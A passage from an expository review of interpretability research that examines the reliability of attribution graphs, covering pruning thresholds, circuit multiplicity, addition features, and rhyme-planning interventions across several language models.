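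Edge overlap is also a stricter measure than overlap between the arrows in published figures. If three "Texas" features each have an edge to "say Austin", a strict setting might keep only one of those edges. The edge overlap would be low, but an analyst who grouped the features would still draw the arrow. *CIRCUS* does not group features or compare the resulting explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanation changes with the threshold.

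### Does the consensus find better edges?

Parekh compares the consensus with two equally large sets of edges from the combined graphs, one with the most influential edges and one with random edges.

| Model and settings | Consensus did better than influential edges | Consensus did better than random edges | Consensus equalled a single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 50 of 50 prompts | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
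| Gemma, 5 non-nested | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 non-nested | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 non-nested | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 non-nested | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The consensus does well on both models with nine non-nested settings, but with five it beats random edges on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts. The method is meant to free the analyst from choosing one threshold, but the analyst must still choose several, and its success varies with that choice. Parekh acknowledges that the stability scores apply only to the chosen family of settings.

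The best single setting for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, beat the nine-setting consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts. Parekh notes that an analyst would not know in advance which setting was best, and the consensus reportedly came within about 2% of it in the share of the graph's total edge weight retained. Even so, the comparison shows how much an analyst could gain by adjusting the threshold for each graph, so a high score on this measure is not evidence that the analyst did not adjust it.

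Stable edges look important simply because pruning keeps the strongest edges, so an edge that survives every setting has to be strong. In an analysis with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had on average about 70 times as much influence as edges that survived only one. The stability score therefore largely measures strength. It could not detect a strong edge that misrepresents the original model, because such an edge would also survive every threshold.

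Interventions can provide more independent evidence. For 20 prompts, Parekh took the consensus nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them into the run on the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards the other answer.

| Nodes replaced | Average shift towards the other answer |
|---|---|
| All nodes from the combined graphs | 34.2 |
| Nodes in the consensus | 19.4 |
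| The same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| The same number of nodes, matched on influence | 1.6 |

Replacing only the consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift that came from replacing every node, compared with 20% for random nodes. The consensus nodes also did better than the matched nodes on 17 of the 20 prompts. This is the best evidence in the study that the consensus contains nodes the model uses.

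The matched nodes are puzzling. They are supposed to have as much influence as the consensus nodes, so they should have more effect than random nodes, but they have less than a quarter as much. Perhaps good matches did not exist because the consensus set already included the most influential nodes. In that case, the control does not rule out influence as the sole reason for the consensus nodes' advantage. Alternatively, influence may poorly predict the effect of this kind of intervention, which would cast doubt on a ranking that the whole procedure relies on. The text and a table also give different *p*-values for the comparison, 0.0004 and 0.0026, but both are small, so this matters less.

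In a separate analysis, an edge's stability had a correlation of only 0.29 with its estimated effect in an intervention. Reporting only stable edges will therefore omit some with large effects and keep some with small ones.

### The same 80% in an image generator

The same threshold can also have different effects in different parts of one model. *DifFRACT* traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes the text prompt and the picture in two streams. Each graph explains the activity of one target feature in one stream. The researchers apply the 80% rule to each stream separately, because ranking both streams together could remove whole regions of one. They keep all error nodes.

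Just before pruning, the 86 graphs had a median of 900 nodes for image targets and a similar 1,010 for text targets. Pruning reduced these medians to 310 and 493, so the same rule kept about a third of the nodes for image targets and about half for text targets.

The researchers attribute this to influence being concentrated in a few nodes in the image stream and spread more evenly in the text stream. If three nodes out of ten carry 80% of the influence, the rule keeps three. If all ten carry equal influence, it keeps eight.

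A larger graph is not necessarily worse. Text and image targets both have graphs pruned by an 80% rule, but in the graphs for text targets, features supply 84% of the target's input on average and error nodes supply about 4%. For image targets, features supply 46% and error nodes 30%. Keeping a fixed number of nodes would make the graphs equally easy to read but would not remove this difference. A reader therefore needs to know the graph's size and the share of the target's input that its features supply, as well as the threshold.

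Analysts also limit the graph before they prune it. *DifFRACT* traces the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes per graph, starting with the most influential. In a test on 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 at the same pruning threshold increased the average number of nodes left after pruning from 317 to 652. The correlation between the graph's predictions and the effects of switching features off rose only from 0.658 to 0.691. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for long prompts, in which the software traces the most influential nodes first and stops at a target number.

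### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Changing the pruning threshold makes the same graph larger or smaller. It would be a deeper problem if quite different circuits explained a behaviour equally well. Philosophers and statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. Standard interpretability tests could not distinguish between them. Because the networks were tiny and trained on toy tasks, the result shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is in language models.

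Later studies looked at language models, mostly with methods that search for the attention heads and MLP layers behind a task. These methods usually average over many prompts, whereas an attribution graph covers only one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The study varied seven choices, including how it switched off components, how it measured success and the size threshold. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

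The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale also used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread. These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The disagreement extended to the mechanism, with about 48% of the analyses locating the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers.

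When Mahale held the size threshold fixed, the rate of disagreement fell only from 73.2% to 70.7%. Fixing the measure of success lowered it to 59.4%. If something similar holds for attribution graphs, agreeing on an 80% threshold would do little to reduce disagreement while analysts could still choose the transcoder or the groups.

The headline figure overstates how much the analyses disagree about where the circuit is, because many of their statements differ only in the circuit size they report. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The methods therefore disagree less than chance would predict, but two reasonable analysts would still name different parts of the model in more than a quarter of cases. More than half of the planned analyses dropped out because they produced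 no circuit, and this happened far more often under some measures of success than others. The study covers only one small model and one task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits may still amount to the same mechanism, based on experiments with Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the input text varied but the task stayed the same, the search method returned circuits with different parts that did the same job. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which circuit is correct. Mahale considers this objection and reports that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable, since their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The two findings are compatible because the first comes from changing the inputs and the second from changing the method of analysis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits made of features, such as those in attribution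 graphs, behave the same way.

Like the choice of settings, the choice of examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits changed when the researchers resampled the data, and were less stable in larger models. This makes it less likely that results from small open models will carry over to commercial ones.

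*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates three sources of variation and reaches a more mixed conclusion. A better search method substantially reduced the variation from resampling. Variation from rewording the prompts arises because the model tends to use different circuits for different sentence templates, so no choice of threshold would remove it. An attribution graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the model answers the same question in other words. The paper considers the third kind of variation largely harmless. A circuit that works well on average can score very badly on single examples, but often only because of how the score is defined.

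*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides the closest evidence for a single prompt. It tested groups of neurons in three families of language models, trying every subset of the group that a typical study would report. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

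If the pattern for neurons also holds for features, prompts with answers the model gives high probability should have fewer alternative explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98% on the Dallas prompt, so that graph may be less ambiguous than most. The 18-layer model gave "basketball" only 65% on the Michael Jordan prompt, so an analyst would have more reason to look for a second circuit that fits that prompt equally well.

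## Checking labels and graphs where the answer is known

Several analyses of the same behaviour can agree and still be wrong. A stronger check is to use a task where researchers can find out what a feature responds to. Addition is one such task, because they can test each feature on every pair of numbers below 100.

Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of check with the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95". They added "calc:" because their 18-layer model does much better with it, but Haiku doesn't need it. Both models have similar families of addition features, but the paper shows the graph for Haiku because its patterns are clearer.

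### One plot for 10,000 problems

The researchers drew an operand plot for each feature active on the "=" sign. The plot is a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, both from 0 to 99. Each of its 10,000 cells shows how active the feature is on the problem with those two numbers.

The shape of the plot shows what the feature responds to. A feature that depends on only one number produces vertical or horizontal stripes. One that responds to an exact sum produces a diagonal line, and one that responds to an approximate sum produces a diagonal band. A feature that responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 produces a regular grid of 100 separate cells. For problems in this format, the plot describes the feature completely, so nobody has to guess from examples.

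The graph for 36 + 59 shows the steps on the last-digit and rough-size paths. An underscore stands for any earlier digits, so "_6" means a number ending in 6. On the last-digit path, "_6" and "_9" features activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a "sum = _5" feature. On the rough-size paths, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. The results combine in a "sum = _95" feature, which promotes the answer.

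The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table. The model needs a step like this because a feature that reads directly from the two numbers cannot detect their sum. The input to such a feature, before its threshold, has the form *p*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) + *c*, with one term for each number and a constant. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total is above zero, its totals on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active on the first two, so it must also be active on at least one of the other two, whose sums are 4 and 6. An intermediate feature for particular pairs of numbers avoids this problem.

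### A wrong label that fits the examples

Before they had these plots, Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features from text snippets, as they do for other prompts, and report making "numerous mistakes". In one case, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because of what came next in the snippets. They also struggled to tell apart rough-size features of different scales. With some features, they couldn't tell whether the feature responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the dataset.

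The first mistake is easy to make because the two labels often predict the same thing:

| Problem | "_6 + _9" feature | "sum = _5" feature |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | Active | Active |
| 16 + 29 = 45 | Active | Active |
| 32 + 53 = 85 | Inactive | Active |
| 36 + 58 = 94 | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the third problem distinguishes a "_6 + _9" feature from a "sum = _5" feature. An analyst who reads snippets on which the "_6 + _9" feature is active will keep seeing numbers that end in 5, which seems to confirm the wrong label, "sum = _5". The feature stays inactive on problems such as 32 + 53, which is evidence against that label, but a display of active examples leaves those problems out. An operand plot shows the difference clearly, because a "sum = _5" feature fills 1,000 cells along parallel diagonals.

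An analyst explaining how the model gets the 5 in 95 expects to find a feature for sums ending in 5, so the wrong label also fits the explanation. Intervening on this prompt might not expose the mistake either, because suppressing the feature should disturb the last digit under both labels. When the researchers suppressed the "_6 + _9" features, the model's answers did spread over a range of about five numbers.

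But with the wrong label, the graph would show the model going straight from the two digits to their sum, which the argument above rules out. The graph would be missing a step in the mechanism, even though it would still explain the correct answer and could still pass the intervention test.

### The answers 98 and 91

The researchers tested the graph with their usual steering factor of −1. Suppressing the "_6" features also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the rough-size features mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98.

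One possible explanation for this number does not fit a second result. Without the 6, the model might have added 9 to itself, which gives 18 and so a last digit of 8, while the rough-size path kept the answer in the nineties. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and say that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt."

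One success in two attempts is weak support for the neat explanation. If the wrong last digit were equally likely to be any of the other nine, at least one of two predictions would be correct about 21% of the time. The graph also contains no path for adding a digit to itself. The researchers reversed the "_6" features instead of setting them to zero, so the intervention did more than remove the 6 from the problem.

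The graph implies only that the last digit will change and the rough size will not. Both 98 and 91 fit that prediction. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the rough-size path but not the last-digit path. Together, these results are good evidence that the paths are separate. If the paper had reported only the 98, many readers would probably have accepted a more detailed explanation that the next experiment contradicts.

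To check whether the structure holds beyond 36 + 59, the researchers also calculated the direct weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt. These weights are often misleading because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers therefore kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, and they could interpret most of the remaining connections. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. This check covers more prompts than most attribution graph studies, which examine one prompt or a few similar ones.

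### Other accounts of addition

Two other studies examined addition without attribution graphs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four open models, using a style of plot that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or pure memorisation. Each heuristic neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many of them together make the right answer more likely.

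The researchers defined types of heuristic by looking at the plots, and a program then assigned neurons to those types. In Llama3-8B, it matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation to at least one type. A match required an overlap of more than 0.6 between the problems that activated the neuron most and the problems the heuristic should cover, so a matched label could still be wrong for many problems. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, average accuracy on the relevant problems fell by 29 points from about 95%. They say it did not fall further because other heuristics also support the answer and some neurons stay inactive on problems that their label covers.

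Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. The helix mentioned earlier is their approximation of a model's internal state for a number *a*:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term tracks the size of the number, and the terms with period 10 track its last digit. To add, the model combines the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, rather like turning the hand of a clock.

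To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then inserted the internal state for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and inserting a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

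| | Unit of analysis | Account of addition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features | Connected heuristics for last digit and size | The features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons | Many separate heuristics | People defined the types of heuristic |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Directions in the model's internal state | One algorithm based on rotation | How the model combines the two helices |

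All three accounts include something that tracks numerical size and something that repeats with the last digit. Ameisen et al. and Nikankin et al. used the same kind of plot and labelled the patterns by eye, so their agreement is limited evidence. Stronger evidence comes from their agreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark, who approached the problem differently.

The accounts differ on whether the model follows an algorithm. Differences between the models studied can't fully explain this, because GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both of the other studies. Some of the disagreement may be about description, since a neuron whose activity repeats every ten numbers could be classed as a last-digit heuristic in one study and as part of a clock in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted periodic functions to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance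 of the real ones.

But some findings do not fit the clock account. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which periodic functions cannot describe. They also found one that promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. A full plot can therefore establish what a feature responds to without showing which account of the whole computation is best.

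### A replication on a partly known circuit

Another way to check a graph is to apply the method to a mechanism that researchers have already described. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025). Such tests seem to be rare. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes published applications of cross-layer transcoders as limited and names only two, including Goodfire's.

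The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, had traced this ability in GPT-2 small. Attention heads bring information about the first year to the end of the sentence, where MLP layers 8 to 11 contribute most to the answer. Neurons in these layers promote years after the first and suppress earlier ones. When the researchers replaced the activity on every connection outside this circuit, the model performed as well as before.

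Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten most likely answers, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest direct effect. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different first years and plotted how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible answer. They selected particularly clear or interesting features by hand, so the published features are not a random sample.

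The graph recovered features that favour later years, and some of their plots broadly resemble those of the known neurons. Goodfire notes that this required much less experimental work than the original study. But the match is incomplete:

- The top feature for the answer "18" strongly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the first year. It would promote 62 even after 90.
- Another feature affects the answer only when the first year is 11, so it looks more like a lookup entry than a general comparison.
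- A third feature, ranked 14th of 137, favours small numbers and works against the task.

Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might remove distracting ones and give a cleaner circuit. It looked only at features at the final position, so it did not test whether the graph recovers how attention heads carry the first year to that position. It also did not report any interventions on the original model or the share of the known circuit that it recovered.

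The choice of task probably helped the method. Goodfire chose the task because researchers had already described its circuit and because it relies heavily on MLP layers, which transcoders are designed to analyse.

The study also found that text examples and plots can lead to different labels. One feature promotes even years after odd ones, but in ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, including odd and even. The feature might equally have two unrelated uses, and the study includes no experiment to distinguish these explanations.

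In other cases, the plot alone would mislead. The feature that affects the answer only after 11 is also active in timestamps, forum posts and technical specifications, before many different numbers below 30. Even a complete plot covers only one sentence template, so it can miss what a feature may do elsewhere. Goodfire could not explain these mismatches, but suggests one possible reason is that the plots measure each feature's direct effect in isolation, whereas features normally act together.

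### From sums to harmful requests

We can't estimate from the addition study how often labels such as "harmful request" are wrong, because Ameisen and colleagues do not say how many features they labelled from text or how many of those labels were wrong. Even an exact error rate for arithmetic would not apply directly to language. People may find it harder to spot a pattern in columns of figures than in requests for dangerous instructions, so broad labels could be more reliable for language. Labels that draw finer distinctions are probably less reliable, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for the dozens of slightly different features related to refusal.

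The kind of error is easier to carry over to other labels. "_6 + _9" describes what a feature responds to, while "sum = _5" describes what usually follows. The label "harmful request" could be ambiguous in the same way. In conversations with a model trained for safety, refusals usually follow harmful requests, so a feature that responds to harmful content and one that prepares a refusal could be active in nearly the same snippets. It would also be hard to tell the two apart with machine-written labels based on those snippets.

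To tell the two labels apart, a researcher needs prompts that, like 32 + 53, lead the labels to different predictions. Examples include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it declines because it lacks information. A researcher could also record the feature's activity on 300 prompts and show it in a partial version of the operand plot, with 30 topics on one axis and 10 ways of asking on the other.

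Such a table would catch some wrong labels, but the researcher would have to choose its axes. Two numbers fully define an addition problem, but a request can vary in topic, form, length, language, tone, earlier conversation and many other ways. If a "harmful request" feature really responded to an urgent tone, a table that varied only the topic and the form of the question might not reveal it.

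## A rhyming couplet: choosing the example and the test

Researchers cannot plot a language feature's activity on every possible input, as they can for an addition feature, so claims about ordinary text depend more on interventions. The study of rhyming poems shows how much interventions can establish and how many choices they involve. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

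A model that writes one word at a time could produce this rhyme in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line freely and then choosing a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" before it starts the line and writing towards it. The researchers concluded that Haiku had planned.

### A plan on the new-line token

The graph runs backwards from the word "rabbit". Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with that sound. The rhyme features then activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the new-line token between the two lines. These candidate features activate "say rabbit" features just before the model writes "rabbit".

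To test this, the researchers changed the features on the new-line token. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at each token in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the new-line token.

Part of that result is expected, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the new-line token, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The "green" feature is more informative, because the researchers could add it at any position and it worked at only one.

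A second graph, for the word "like", supports the claim that the model writes the line to lead up to its rhyme. The "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to wording that suits "habit". The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that its structure changed to fit the new ending.

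To test beyond this one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received both words, that is 35 of 50 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The scoring is not entirely clear, because one line in the published list of successes ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit".

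The random sample makes this result more general than the one from the carrot couplet. It shows that Haiku can write towards a word that someone else has planted, but not how often Haiku plants such a word itself. In one poem, the planted word overrode the rhyme, and the model ended a line with "green" although the line before it ended in "light".

### Why only half the poems?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

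The two explanations can also be true together. Let *q* be the share of poems in which the model plans and *c* the share of those plans that the transcoder captures. If the researchers never mistook another feature for a plan, then

$$q \times c \approx 0.5$$

The researchers detected planning in half of the poems, but the true rate depends on how many plans the transcoder captures. If it captures every plan, the model plans in half of the poems; if it captures 80%, the model plans in about 63%; and if it captures half, the model always plans. The figure was published without the number of poems or an explanation of how the researchers chose them.

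Researchers could distinguish between the explanations without using features by copying the model's whole internal state at the new-line token from one poem to another and checking whether the rhyme carries over. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this on Haiku, but later studies have run this and other tests on open models.

### Planning in other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which Ameisen co-wrote, sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). The paper tests Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines of couplets and traces up to 100 successful rhymes per model.

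The graphs suggest that most of the second line involves little planning in the larger models. Some features detect that the line is about to end. They direct attention back to the first line, where the model gets the rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, the best model rhymed about 60% of the time, so the 40% result is fair evidence of forward planning.

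The test found little evidence of backward planning. The researchers took lines written with and without steering, removed the last word, and asked the steered model to finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines led up to that rhyme no better than the unsteered ones. A small minority of couplets involved features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night".

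The same paper found clearer evidence of planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually managed this, and switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. A model can therefore plan one word ahead even if it rarely plans a whole line of verse.

Models of similar size also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". On a sample of 100 couplets, the feature was also active on the new-line token after the first line, but not after the second, where no rhyme remains to plan. Steering at the first new-line token can change Gemma's rhymes. A similar feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B does not show this pattern, and steering at that token does not change the rhymes.

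*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. The researchers trained them on 1,000 generated couplets and validated them on another 200. The probes predicted the rhyme word better from the end of the first line and the new-line token than from later positions. Across Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, information about the rhyme word emerged at the new-line token as model size increased. But a probe can find information that the model never uses.

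*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most extensive negative result, from a test of four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. No attribution graph software was available for the public cross-layer transcoders used in the study, so Jacopin chose features by the words they promote. This method favours "say X" features and could miss features that represent a plan.

In the version closest to the original experiment, the prompt ended at a new-line token and the model wrote the next line. The intervention had a strong effect, but on the first word of the line rather than the rhyme. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the new line began with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples, and it typically still ended in the poem's own rhyme.

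Jacopin also ran the test without features. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Copying the whole internal state at the new-line token from one poem into the other made the second poem take the first one's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). The two states did differ, so the token held some information about the third line's ending, but the model made little or no use of it to choose the rhyme. An incomplete transcoder cannot explain this result, but the test covered only Gemma 2 2B.

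| Study | Models | Sample | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unstated number of poems; 25 for injection | Planned words in about half; injected word ends the line in 70% of cases |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 985 first lines | New rhyme in about 40% of steered lines for larger models; little backward planning |
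| *What's the plan?* | Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | 100 couplets for the Gemma feature | Steering at the new-line token works in Gemma but not in Llama |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen, Gemma and Llama | 1,200 couplets | Probes find rhyme information at the new-line token, increasingly with scale |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | 8,640 lines in steering tests; 1,260 with copied states | None found at the new-line token |

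None of the later figures measures how often a model plans without intervention, so none is directly comparable to "about half". Jacopin describes the negative result as a boundary condition, not a refutation, because Haiku is far larger than the models in the study. The later work still makes one of the two explanations for the other half more plausible. If some models rhyme competently while doing little or nothing at the new-line token, Haiku may do the same in some of its poems.

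Jacopin's results are also a reason for caution about experiments that find an effect at only one token. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, steering worked best at the last token in all 247 cases with a detectable effect. Randomly chosen features usually had their largest effect there too, because that position directly affects the next word. So a sharp peak at one token is not enough to show planning. But this direct effect cannot explain the result for Haiku, where the peak came several words before the rhyme.

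### A finding the researchers did not expect

Lindsey and colleagues report that they initially expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line to promote "rabbit". Instead, they found features for the candidate words on the new-line token. Because this result contradicted their expectation, confirmation bias is a less likely explanation for it. A team looking only for support for its first idea could have stopped at the "say rabbit" features, which are consistent with improvisation.

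This is real evidence in the researchers' favour, but it applies mainly to the discovery. Once they had seen the new-line features, they hypothesised planning and designed the interventions with that in mind. Planning is also a more striking result than improvisation, so researchers have reason to welcome it whatever they first expected.

Surprise can also affect which cases a team publishes. Suppose a team correctly predicts the results for 30 prompts and is wrong about 10. If it prefers to write about unexpected results, most of its published cases will be surprises, even though three-quarters of its predictions were right. A long list of surprises therefore doesn't show that an analysis was free of bias.

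The researchers fixed their labels before the interventions, so they could not rename the "rabbit" group after a failed test. They were less strict about choosing cases, saying only that they "endeavored" to run validation experiments after identifying the case studies. That wording allows for exceptions, and the paper doesn't list any. If some tests came earlier, a case that failed could have been left out without readers knowing.

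The study was not preregistered. Preregistration would have recorded that the researchers expected improvisation before anyone saw the graph, so readers would not have to rely on their recollection. It could also have specified the details of the interventions in advance.

The study also lacked a blinded comparison, which would test the feature labels. An analyst who knows that the line ends in "rabbit" will notice any feature on the new-line token that concerns rabbits. In this couplet, such a feature might be active because the first line mentions a carrot. The "habit" features, the connections from the rhyme features and the effects of the interventions all count against that explanation. It would be harder to dismiss for a poem where the analyst has only found a feature for the final word. In a blinded comparison, analysts could look at the new-line features from many poems, without seeing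 the second lines, and try to predict each rhyme word.

### Choosing the layer

Fixing the labels in advance left two important settings open: the layer and the strength of each intervention. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect.

There is a good technical reason to try several end layers. Constrained patching blocks indirect effects up to the chosen end layer. If the range ends too early, it leaves out some of what the feature writes. If it ends too late, it includes layers where intermediate features act, and those features can no longer pass the change on. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. As the end layer moves later, the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and shrink after it. This prediction can be tested with results from a full sweep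 of end layers, but not with the best layer's result alone.

Choosing the largest value also exaggerates the effect. Suppose an intervention has no real effect on average, and the results at ten layers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten will average about 1.54. If every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, the average becomes

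$$E[\text{largest of ten}] \approx 1.54\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The exaggeration is about 1.09 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.49 with a correlation of 0.9. Results from neighbouring layers are probably strongly correlated, because a change applied up to layer 10 largely repeats the one applied up to layer 9. The exaggeration is therefore probably well below 1.54, but still above zero.

The comparison with random draws is loose because repeating an intervention on the same prompt should give the same result. The "noise" is the side effects that a large change happens to have at one layer but not at another. Researchers can account for these by running the same search with random features and comparing the largest effects. Jacopin did something similar across token positions. In the two most successful combinations of model and transcoder, the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and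 0.85, while no random control raised the target word above 0.00007 at any position.

The choice of layer matters most for claims about the size of an effect. It is a poor explanation for the couplet results, because a side effect would be unlikely to produce a sensible line that ends in the chosen word. It is also a poor explanation for the state-swap result, in which the model output the predicted capital.

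### Choosing the strength

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering factors as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they use negative values. For example, the group "say _A" in the acronym graph needed a factor of −5. When they add a feature from another prompt, they often make it much more active than it normally is. They suspect such strong interventions are necessary because each experiment captures only part of the mechanism.

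That explanation is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise. If an intervention has no effect at −1, the graph may be wrong or the intervention may be too weak. A researcher who keeps increasing the strength until something happens will usually decide that the intervention was too weak.

Reporting the result at every strength is more informative. In their study of opposites, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms in English, French and Chinese. They used six times the activation from the synonym prompt, which they call unnatural, but they also report that about four times that activation was enough to switch the answer in each language. This consistency suggests that they did not just find a strength that happened to work for each prompt.

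Jacopin points out that the original paper gives no numerical strength for the couplet. Jacopin tried eight strengths on each of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The best value ranged from 1 to 25, and in one combination the effect weakened steadily as the strength increased. Someone who used the same strength for all seven would have misjudged most of them.

The choice of feature mattered even more. In one small Qwen model, injecting a different feature raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times, though the baseline was so low that the final probability was still only 0.9%. The location test on the carrot couplet also used one "green" feature, which the researchers had found in a separate poem, and the paper does not show how other features would have performed there.

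A very strong intervention could make a model output a word without any planning. This is roughly what happened in the small models, where the injected word appeared immediately. In Haiku, the word usually came at the end of a line that led up to it, a delay that the intervention's strength alone does not easily explain.

### What an intervention can get wrong

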